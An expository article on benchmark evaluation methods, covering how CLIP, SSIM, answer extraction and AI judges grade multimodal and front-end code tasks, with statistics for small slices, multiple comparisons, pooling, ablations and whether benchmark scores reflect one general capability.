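The numerator multiplies matching numbers from the two lists and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the lists' lengths as vectors, so identical pictures score 1. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions, so the numbers mostly describe what kind of thing a picture shows. The usual versions also shrink the picture to a few hundred pixels across, which makes ordinary text on a web page unreadable. A copy of a shop's page with the right layout and photographs but the wrong product names and prices would probably still score close to 1. DesignBench grades the appearance of generated pages with only CLIP and SSIM, so none of its generation scores checks the wording directly.

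SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches at the same position in two pictures and averages the results. For patches x and y,

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is a patch's average brightness and σ² is the variance of its brightness. The covariance σₓᵧ is high when both patches are light and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero.

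Comparing two blank white patches gives a score of 1, so if the same 60% of two pages is blank, those areas contribute 0.6 to the average whatever the rest contains. But moving a paragraph down by half a line puts black letters where the original has white gaps. This sharply lowers the score for those patches, although few visitors would notice the change.

The two measures can rank models differently. On DesignBench's plain HTML pages, the smaller Llama came last of nine models by CLIP, at 0.63, but fourth by SSIM, at 0.67. By SSIM it was just ahead of Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which scored 0.76 by CLIP. One possible reason is that a page with a lot missing still shares the original's background.

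### Finding the answer in the text

A multiple-choice question has one right letter, but a model may write "B", "The answer is (B)", or three paragraphs that rule out everything except B. An automatic grader needs a rule for identifying the chosen letter in all of these. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such rules matter by auditing eight text-only cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models.

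| Model | Choice of rule | Score with the first rule | Score with the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | search the written answer for a pattern, or compare the probabilities of the options | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | the same choice | 85.9% | 59.2% |
| Primus-Merged | require an exact match, or only a match at the start of the answer | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-4, on another benchmark | count unreadable answers as wrong, or leave them out | 0.2% | 100.0% |

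The first two rows use the same questions, but Qwen3.6 leads Gemma-4 by 40 points under one scoring rule and trails it by 27 under the other. Neither rule is always better, because a pattern search penalizes unexpected phrasing, while comparing the probabilities of the options doesn't let a model reason before it answers. The last row repeats the mistake of averaging only the charts that ran. This time the average covers only the answers the rule could read, which for Gemma-4 were two out of 1,000, both correct.

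In another case, a benchmark allowed GPT-5.4 only five tokens per answer, fewer than the service accepts, so every request failed. The extraction rule then searched the error messages for answer letters and found enough correct ones to give the model 0.3%. With a workable limit, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

These are extreme cases. Eight of the ten models scored differently when graded by option probabilities instead of written answers, but the median change was only 2.8 points. Even so, when Berriche and colleagues standardized the whole procedure, including prompts and length limits, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Their standardized procedure uses an AI judge to read the answers, which avoids brittle rules but adds the judge's own mistakes.

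They suggest that similar mechanical faults may occur outside cybersecurity but did not test this. Multiple-choice questions about pictures need the same extraction step, so the same faults can presumably occur there.

### The human check on DesignBench's judge

In DesignBench, GPT-4o grades each edit and repair from 0 to 10 and explains its grade. Grades of 0 to 3 mean poor, 4 to 6 partial, 7 or 8 good, and 9 or 10 excellent. To check these grades, Xiao and colleagues had the five PhD students who built the benchmark review 359 edits and 111 repairs and settle each case by majority vote. GPT-4o was right on 95.54% of the edits and 91.89% of the repairs, so it misgraded 16 edits and 9 repairs. Nine models attempted every task, so the check covered about one output in nine.

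The paper doesn't specify what counted as a correct grade. Matching the students' exact grade would be much harder for GPT-4o than giving one in the same band. It also matters whether the students saw GPT-4o's grade first, because a student might accept a 7 for an edit they would have given a 5 themselves.

Xiao and colleagues also report kappa values of 0.86 for edits and 0.84 for repairs. Kappa measures how much the students agreed with one another, after allowing for chance:

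κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the students agreed and pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. If two people would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 93% of the time, kappa is (0.93 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.86. A high kappa means the students' verdicts are consistent enough to test a judge against, but it doesn't measure how well GPT-4o's verdicts match theirs.

The 95.54% figure does measure agreement with the judge, but it isn't corrected for chance. Suppose 90 of 100 edits are good and all the students correctly identify which ones, so the kappa among the students is 1. A judge that approves every edit would agree with them 90% of the time, but its kappa with them would be 0. The better models' edits average about 8 out of 10 on DesignBench, so good grades were probably common in the sample. A kappa between GPT-4o and the students would have been more informative.

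For Chart2Code, Tang and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates compare generated charts with the originals. They report that the students' scores correlated strongly with those of their judge, GPT-5-mini. As with FullFront's Code Score, this supports using the judge's scores to compare charts, but not treating them as absolute grades.

### Judges against experts on web pages

Two studies from 2025 tested AI judges on web pages more thoroughly and reached very different figures. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 654 pairs of pages that models had built for the same request. Experts marked which page was better or called a tie. The best AI judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts' labels on 70.3% of the pairs, compared with 84.6% for people. In *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), front-end engineers scored six models' answers to 280 requests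 for things such as web applications and small games. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked pairs of answers the same way as the engineers 90.95% of the time, compared with 71.3% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a judge in both studies but reached only 65.8% in WebDevJudge, so the choice of judge alone doesn't explain the difference. Ties account for some of it. The experts called 109 of the 654 pairs a tie, so a judge that never called a tie could reach at most 83%. Gemini also had better information in ArtifactsBench, where it received a checklist written for each task and three screenshots, taken before, during and after somebody used the page. In WebDevJudge it received general criteria and one screenshot of each page as it first appeared.

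Screenshots made a large difference in ArtifactsBench. Gemini agreed with the benchmark's engineers 79.1% of the time when it had only the code, 87.1% with one screenshot added, and 90.95% with several. With the screenshots and no code, it agreed 74.9% of the time. In WebDevJudge, adding the opening screenshot to the code raised Gemini's agreement by only about one point. A screenshot taken before anyone has clicked on the page can't show whether the buttons work. The results differ between the two benchmarks, so an agreement figure from one doesn't apply to another just because both use the same judge.

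Judges did better when they compared two pages directly. GPT-4.1's agreement in WebDevJudge fell from 70.3% to 60.9% when it graded each page separately on several five-point scales and Li and colleagues compared the totals. Replacing the scales with a list of yes-or-no checks raised agreement to 65.0%. DesignBench's judge grades each output separately, so it can't benefit from a direct comparison.

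But the order of the pages can bias direct comparisons. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which of two pages was better, then swapped the order and asked again. In 15.8% of the pairs, it chose the second page both times. Its overall agreement with the experts didn't reveal this bias. Agreement barely changed after the swap, because the better page came first about as often as it came second.

The AI judges also took requirements too literally. One test page was supposed to let users rate a "Demonstration" with stars, but the model labelled the row "Presentation". Graders had instructions to accept equivalent features with different wording. The AI judges rejected the row, although people accepted it.

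Even the experts' verdicts depend on their instructions. Without a checklist, two experts agreed with each other on only 65% of a sample, and with the original users' votes on 53%. With a checklist for each request, agreement between experts rose to about 90%. A checklist makes people more careful, but it also determines in advance which qualities count. Agreement with these experts is therefore weaker evidence that an automatic grader would choose the page users prefer.

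### When a judge grades its own work

GPT-4o judges DesignBench's edits and repairs, but it is also one of the models being tested, and it may prefer answers written in its own style. It also translated the edit samples into Angular and plain HTML/CSS. This could also help it on those samples, because GPT-4o wrote the first version of both the code to be edited and the reference answer, although students corrected them.

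There is no sign that the translations gave GPT-4o a large advantage. The judge ranked it fourth on React edits and second on Vue edits, which are originals, and third on Angular and first on plain HTML/CSS, which are translations. It led by less than 0.1 points on HTML/CSS and trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.85 on Angular. This comparison couldn't detect a general preference for GPT-4o's own style, though, because that would raise its grades in all four categories. Having another company's model regrade the same outputs would be a better test.

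Sun and colleagues ran such a test for FullFront, whose main judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four judges and a group of human experts scored the same 200 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored its own pages 0.38 points higher than the experts did, but it also scored pages by GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet higher, by 0.37 and 0.39 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as a judge, scored all three models about 0.84 points lower than the experts did. Neither judge favoured its own pages, but the same page would get about 1.2 points more from Gemini 2.5 Flash than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grades out of 10 from benchmarks with different judges are therefore not comparable.

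ArtifactsBench gives more reason to suspect that judges favor their own output. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored itself at 56.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 55.8. When Qwen2.5-VL 72B was the judge, it scored Claude at 78.9 and Gemini at 71.0, and ranked two other models above Gemini as well. This could be self-preference, but Gemini also agreed with the engineers far more often than Qwen did, so its ranking may be more accurate. In a later round, the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 above itself.

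Zhang and colleagues note that the two judges' rankings are largely consistent and differ mostly among the top models. They also found 94.4% consistency between their ranking and one based on users' votes in WebDev Arena. This score falls as models move further from their places in the other ranking, and random orders would average about 33%. The benchmark is good at separating strong models from weak ones, but the two judges disagree about which of the top two models is better.

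### Errors that differ between slices

Graders can have the same accuracy but tend to make opposite mistakes. Li and colleagues wrote 502 checks, each testing whether one feature of a page works. GPT-4.1, which read the code, and UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operated the page, were both right 75.1% of the time. GPT-4.1 passed 90% of the working features, but the reported figures imply that it also passed about 44% of the broken ones, presumably because code can look right and still fail. The agent passed only about 19% of the broken features, but it also failed 30% of the working ones because it sometimes got lost on a page and marked the feature as broken.

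Let q be the share of features in a slice that really work, r the share of working features that the grader passes, and f the share of broken ones that it passes. The benchmark then reports a pass rate of

rq + f(1 − q)

If r and f are the same in two slices, the reported gap between the slices is (r − f) times the real one. For GPT-4.1 this factor is about 0.46, so a real gap of 20 points between easy and hard pages would be reported as about 9. The gap shrinks but doesn't reverse, as long as the grader passes working features more often than broken ones. If the error rates differ between slices, they can create a gap or hide one, as in these invented cases.

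| Case | Tier | Features that really work | Working features passed (r) | Broken features passed (f) | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false gap | Easy | 60% | 95% | 10% | 61% |
| | Hard | 60% | 80% | 10% | 52% |
| A hidden gap | Easy | 70% | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| | Hard | 50% | 90% | 44% | 67% |

The first case could happen if an agent gets lost more often on complicated pages. The second could happen if a judge reads the code and longer programs contain more functions that look right but do nothing.

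FullFront's results suggest that this happens in practice. Models built some pages from a screenshot and others from a written description. People and the Gemini judge judged the pages by the same ten criteria, and the people did not know which model had built each page.

| Grade out of 10 | Gemini judge: from a picture | from words | People: from a picture | from words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
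| InternVL2.5-78B | 4.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| **Mean of all ten models** | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

The automatic judge scores models slightly higher when they work from words, but people score them higher when they work from a picture, and do so for nine of the ten models. Yet within each kind of task, the judge ranks the models in almost the same order as people do, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.94. A grader can therefore pass the usual validation on each kind of task and still be wrong about which input helps more. Part of the disagreement may come from the use of different pages, since people rated 50 pages per model for each kind of task while the judge's averages cover 200.

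CLIP's reliability also depends on the task. Its ranking of the ten models has a correlation of 0.99 with people's on interactive pages but only 0.73 on pages built from words. GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-78B and LLaVA-OneVision all have a CLIP score of 0.74 on pages built from words, although people gave them 6.2, 4.2 and 4.4. In a second set of pages, for which Grok-4 wrote the references, the correlation for pages built from words fell to 0.31. That correlation covers only six models, so one or two large disagreements could account for much of the fall.

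Answer extraction can distort a context ablation in a similar way. A model that normally answers with a letter may write a cautious paragraph when the picture is missing. If the extraction rule can't find the letter there, the score falls even when the model chose the right option, and the picture seems more useful than it was.

A grader's errors can also affect which difficulty tier a task is placed in. Zhang and colleagues sorted their tasks into easy, medium and hard based on the scores of more than 30 models. If the judge is too strict about one kind of animation, tasks with that animation will end up in the hard tier, and new models' low scores will then seem to confirm that they are hard.

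To detect such errors, testers need human grades from every group of tasks they want to compare. DesignBench's check found that GPT-4o misgraded 4.5% of edits and 8.1% of repairs, but the paper doesn't break down the nine misgraded repairs by difficulty. If 37 of the 111 checked repairs were hard, and all nine errors were among them and 3 points too low, the hard tier's average would be 0.7 points too low, more than half the reported drop of 1.3 points between easy and hard repairs. Errors spread evenly across the difficulty tiers would hardly affect the comparison. For FullFront, people have already rated 50 pages per model for each kind of task, so publishing the judge's average for those same pages would show whether the reversal is real.

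## How many tasks does each slice of the results need?

Even with a perfect grader, a model's score would depend on which tasks happened to be in the test. This matters more in small slices, and every new axis divides the same tasks into smaller slices. DesignBench has only 27 or 28 repair tasks for each framework, so splitting them evenly into easy, medium and hard would leave about nine in each slice.

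### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that the builders could have used. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the score gives a 95% confidence interval. If testers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. At a success rate of 50%, the margin is about 5 points for 430 tasks, 19 points for 28 and 33 points for nine.

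For grades out of 10, the variance of the grades replaces p(1 − p). DesignBench's tables have no error bars, but if a model's repair grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 and each difficulty tier has 37 repairs, the margin for the difference between two tiers is about 1.1 points. GPT-4o's drop of 1.4 points between easy and hard repairs would be slightly larger than that, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop of 0.3 would be well within it.

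The formula assumes that the average of the results follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples. Xiao and colleagues report that 26 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 28 Angular repairs compiled. The formula gives an interval from 83% to 102% for that result, but the rate can't exceed 100%. All 28 of GPT-4o's repairs compiled, so the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 28 successes don't prove that its repairs will always compile.

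The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, using the standard error at that rate instead of at the observed one:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives a range of about 77% to 98% for 26 successes out of 28, and 88% to 100% for 28 out of 28, so the two ranges overlap heavily. For five successes out of nine, the range is 27% to 81%, which is so wide that it gives almost no information about the model.

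In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated results with known success rates. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve for large samples.) With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates on the results. For 26 out of 28, the Bayesian interval is also about 77% to 98%.

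All these intervals are calculated as if the grades were correct. Adding tasks reduces the effect of chance, but not that of a judge that is consistently too generous. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore warns against running statistics on an AI judge's raw scores and against reporting no uncertainty at all.

### Tasks that share a source

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. DesignBench has 359 edit tasks, but 146 of them are translations of others. If each translation has a different original, the 359 edits give as much information as between about 200 and 359 independent ones, depending on how often a model gets the same result on both versions.

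The MGSM test has 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 mathematics questions. Miller found that allowing for the shared questions nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) holds the number of tasks fixed and varies only the number of sources. It uses GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling in templates with different details. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

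A standard formula from survey research, the design effect, estimates how much sharing sources raises the variance:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. On GSM-Symbolic ρ was about 0.74, so with ten problems per template the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The loss of information is often much smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, which takes programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

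A tester can adjust for shared sources after the fact only if the slice has enough different sources. If every hard Angular repair came from the same website, the results couldn't show how much scores vary between websites. Qiu estimates this variation from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of ten earlier systems predicted the typical effect for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

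### Comparing models on the same tasks

If each of two models passes half of 28 tasks and the tester treats their results as unrelated, the margin for the difference between their scores is 26 points, which is larger than the margin for either score alone. A paired comparison can reduce this margin by computing the difference on each task first, because models tend to fail the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. For 28 tasks, the margin would then be about 19 points.

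The sign test is a simple way to compare two models on pass-or-fail tasks. It counts only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails, because the rest don't help to separate them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o got different results on two of the 28 Angular repairs, and GPT-4o won both. If the models were equally good, the same model would win both half the time, so this is no evidence of a difference. For a result that would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, a model that loses none of these tasks has to win at least six, which is two thirds of a nine-task slice.

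Testers can also run each task several times. Part of the variance in a score comes from the choice of tasks, and part from the model giving different answers to the same task. Averaging over K answers per task divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models at around 50% accuracy, a difference needs to be about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers.

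Xiao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0. Miller advises against using this setting to remove the second kind of variation. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0% to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, it always gets the questions above 50% right and the others wrong. The score is then as noisy as one based on a single answer per question at the normal temperature, and more runs can't reduce the noise.

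Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To detect a difference of δ between two models, the number of tasks should be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the gap between the two models' chances of success, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's results vary on the same task. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If ω² is 1/9 and the models' results don't vary from run to run, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 tasks, more than DesignBench contains.

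The table applies the formula to slices of different sizes, using Miller's illustrative values of 1/9 for ω² and 1/6 for each σ². The figures for nine tasks are very rough.

| Tasks in the slice | Example in DesignBench | Smallest detectable difference: one answer per task | ten answers per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | all generation tasks | 9 points | 5 points |
| 111 | all repairs | 18 points | 10 points |
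| 28 | repairs in one framework | 35 points | 20 points |
| 9 | hard repairs in one framework | 62 points | 35 points |

Repeated runs are worthwhile, but even with ten answers per task, a framework's 28 repairs can only separate models whose scores are very far apart. Much larger slices can also fail to separate models with similar scores. TRIAD, the benchmark for searching with pictures and text, has 1,000 requests in each of its six main parts. Wu and colleagues calculated the smallest difference they could reliably detect between one pair of neighbours in each part's ranking. The median was 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the median gap between the neighbours was 0.012. With 100 requests per part, the smallest detectable difference would have been 0.036, three times the typical gap.

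### Hundreds of comparisons

DesignBench has three kinds of work with three difficulty tiers each, which makes nine slices. Nine models form 36 pairs, so comparing every pair in every slice takes 324 tests. If all the models were equally good and each test had a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 16 tests would still show a significant difference. Someone who searches a large table for surprising results will therefore find some by chance alone.

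The Holm correction keeps the risk of any false alarm in a group of tests at 5% or less. The tester sorts the tests by p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work. With m tests, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Once one test fails, all the tests after it fail too. For example, with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two tests pass and the third fails, so the fourth also fails, even though its p-value is below its own limit.

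This is too strict for very small slices. If one model wins all nine tasks in a slice, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.004. With 36 pairs of models, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.0014. Even the most one-sided result possible wouldn't pass, so testing every pair of models in such a slice is pointless.

TRIAD shows that a result can remain significant after correction and still be hard to interpret. When Wu and colleagues removed the picture from each request but kept a written description of the reference product, the average score rose in 10 of 44 comparisons. Six of these ten differences were significant after a Holm correction, but Wu and colleagues decline to describe those six as significant gains in the average score.

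The reason is that they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the rank totals of the gains and losses. Suppose that removing the picture lowers the score by 0.01 to 0.08 on eight requests and raises it by 0.5 on two. The average goes up, but the losses have ranks 1 to 8, which add up to 36, while the gains share ranks 9 and 10, which add up to only 19. With enough requests following this pattern, the test would find a significant loss even though the average rose.

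Making fewer comparisons makes the correction less strict. If a team chooses three main comparisons before seeing any results, the strictest limit is 0.017 instead of 0.00015. In a sign test, one model has to win seven tasks without losing any, instead of 14. The team can still publish the other 321 comparisons as leads to check on new tasks. But it has to choose the three in advance, because if it picks the three largest differences afterwards, it has to correct for all 324 comparisons.

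### Pooling results across slices

The other slices also contain information about a small one. If a model fixes half of all faulty pages but only two of nine hard Angular ones, its true rate on the hard Angular pages is probably higher than 22%, because bad luck is likely to be part of the reason for such a low result. A hierarchical model (a statistical model, not a language model) treats the slices as related and moves each one's estimate towards the average. In a simple version,

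estimate = w × slice result + (1 − w) × overall result, where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across slices. If τ is 10 points and the standard error for nine tasks is 17, w is about 0.26 and the estimate is 43%. If the same 22% came from 430 tasks, the estimate would be about 24%, because the estimate for a large slice depends mostly on its own results.

Bowyer and colleagues tested a hierarchical model on simulated questions in related groups, and it was the only method they tried whose intervals were reliable at every sample size. The test favoured it, though, because they had generated the results from the same statistical model. Researchers already use hierarchical models for other repeated data. In *LearnLM* (2024), which evaluated Google's Gemini as a tutor, each participant tried every system several times, so the analysis used hierarchical regressions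 to avoid counting those sessions as independent evidence.

Pooling can hide the particular weaknesses a benchmark is supposed to find. If the model really fixes only 22% of hard Angular pages, the estimate of 43% is far too high. It is better to move the estimate towards the rate predicted from the model's results on all hard repairs and all Angular repairs. A general weakness in Angular would then remain visible, and only a weakness specific to hard Angular repairs would look smaller than it is. Since the result depends on such choices, testers should publish the raw counts as well. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistics for language research, also advises researchers to describe the hierarchical model they used and justify its assumptions.

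### What more precision costs

Dividing a benchmark by difficulty or framework requires no extra runs, but keeping the slices the same size requires more tasks. For a margin of error of 10 points at a 50% success rate, each slice requires about 96 tasks. Covering repairs in all 12 combinations of four frameworks and three difficulty tiers would therefore require about 1,150 faulty pages, and DesignBench has 111. Students fixed those pages, and at their pace the additional fixes would take about 235 hours, not counting the time to find the pages.

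Adding an input axis requires more runs but no more tasks. One pass through DesignBench takes 900 runs. Testing each edit and repair with the picture alone, the code alone and both together raises the total to 1,840. Based on the average times that Xiao and colleagues report, running the tasks one after another would then take about 17 hours per model instead of about 9.5.

Their API fees averaged $52 per model, or about three to six cents per run, depending on whether the figure includes the extra conditions. Ten runs of every repair would cost less than $70 per model. For a benchmark like this, repeating runs is far cheaper than having people write new tasks, but more runs can't make nine tasks representative of all hard Angular repairs.

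Large test collections can be much more expensive to run. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) cites a figure of over 4,000 GPU hours, or over $10,000 in API fees, for testing one model on HELM, a broad collection of language tests. It also shows that 100 carefully chosen questions can estimate a model's accuracy on all of MMLU with an average error below 2%. Adaptive selection with M3IRT similarly aims to reduce the number of questions needed. But 100 questions across MMLU's 57 subjects is fewer than two per subject, which is enough to estimate the overall score but too few for a useful profile of accuracy by subject.

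### Changing one input at a time

Suppose a tester wants to know how much each of four inputs contributes to repairs: the picture, the code, the name of the fault and its location. A full crossing tests every combination, which takes 2⁴ = 16 conditions, or 1,776 runs for 111 repairs. Removing one input at a time takes five conditions, or 555 runs, but it can't detect interactions between inputs. In these invented results, the model always has the picture and the code.

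| Repairs that succeed | Fault not named | Fault named |
|---|---|---|
| **Location not given** | 30% | 70% |
| **Location given** | 70% | 72% |

If a tester starts with every input and removes one at a time, the success rate falls by only 2 points without the name and 2 points without the location, so the tester might drop both. The rate would then fall by 42 points, because either one is enough but the model needs at least one of them. Starting with neither and adding one at a time is just as misleading. Each raises the success rate by 40 points from 30%, which wrongly suggests that adding both would raise it to 110%.

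The tester can find this interaction by adding a condition that leaves out both the name and the location, for a total of six conditions and 666 runs. This only works for pairs the tester thought to check, and it wouldn't show whether the interaction changes when the picture is missing too. Estimates of interactions are also less precise, because they combine four scores. If the four scores were independent and each came from 111 tasks at a 50% success rate, the margin would be about 19 points, compared with 13 for a difference between two scores. Using the same tasks in every condition should reduce both margins.

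For TRIAD, Wu and colleagues tested every combination of 11 system configurations, two formats (single requests and conversations), two kinds of product, and four versions of the input. This made 176 combinations, each with 1,000 requests. The average rose without the picture in ten cases, all from configurations that ranked sixth to tenth on the complete input. Testing only the best system would have suggested that the picture always helps.

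Some results can be broken down by two dimensions at once without extra runs. DesignBench reports repair grades by difficulty and by input, but not by both together. Average repair grades are slightly lower when models get the picture and the code than when they get the code alone, but the picture could still help on hard faults and hurt on easy ones. The models have apparently already attempted every repair with each input, so Xiao and colleagues could check this by regrouping the existing grades. With about 37 repairs in each difficulty tier, they would probably detect only a large effect.

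## Do the separate axes measure separate abilities?

Smaller slices need more tasks, and those tasks add little information if a model's overall strength already determines how it does on each slice. If the models that read documents well were nearly always the ones that count objects and repair pages well, one underlying ability would account for most of the results, and further axes would mainly add work and random error. Anyone who defends reporting a separate score for each axis has to answer this argument.

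### How one component can explain most scores

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when plotting one set against the other gives a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when the plot gives a falling straight line. In this invented example, six models take a test of document reading and a test of spatial understanding.

| | Weak 1 | Weak 2 | Weak 3 | Strong 1 | Strong 2 | Strong 3 |
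|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 20 | 25 | 30 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Spatial understanding | 30 | 25 | 20 | 80 | 75 | 70 |

The correlation between the two tests over all six models is 0.95. Principal component analysis finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component weights both tests equally, so it is effectively the average, and it captures 97% of the variance. The second component is the difference between the two scores and captures the other 3%. A model's average is enough to predict both its scores to within five points.

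If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair among ten tests correlates at 0.7, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance. Finding that benchmarks correlate strongly and finding that one component explains most of the results are therefore the same finding.

Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it compared. The median was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 between categories, although the notes on method swap these two numbers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance.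 In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first component accounted for almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components were larger than random data would produce.

The share can be higher still when the sample is small. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for five benchmarks and 19 models. Yet the same study found a correlation of only 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a programming test. Some of its correlations rest on as few as five models, so both numbers are weak evidence.

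### Epoch AI's common scale

The most ambitious use of the single-ability idea came in December 2025, when Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They borrowed the curve from item response theory and applied it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = sigmoid(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 88% for GPT-5, which has an estimated capability of 2.65, and 33% for GPT-4o, which has an estimated capability of 1.77. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

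The dataset had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. This makes it useful for tracking progress over years, because most benchmarks saturate much sooner.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the combined score explained an average of 81% of the variance. It also explained 85% of the variance in time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), which measures how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%. The combined score thus predicted a separate measure better than most of its component benchmarks did, which is a stronger argument for it than correlations among those benchmarks.

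Ho and colleagues say that no single number can capture a model's capabilities and that they assumed one could for simplicity. Exceptions to this assumption include GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark on which Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI, whose live index uses this method, also warns that a highly specialized model can score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

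Another limitation is that the method weights each benchmark regardless of how much it overlaps with the others, so splitting one benchmark into two similar slices roughly doubles its influence. If Xiao and colleagues added no new data but submitted DesignBench's twelve combinations of task and framework as twelve benchmarks, front-end code would count about twelve times as much.

### What remains after the general component

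Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after accounting for general capability. The first component of Epoch's data captured about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights for tests of agents, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights for VideoMME (video understanding), VPCT (visual physics) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

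This component doesn't separate tests with pictures from tests without them. OSUniverse and VideoMME both involve visual input, yet their weights are 0.37 and −0.35. So "takes images" describes a test's input and may not name an ability. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch filled them in using the five most similar models, which may make the data look more regular than they are.

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same correlations, with a dominant component expected in both. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. If a developer neglected one type of task, performance on it would still improve in the deep world but would fall behind in the contingent one.

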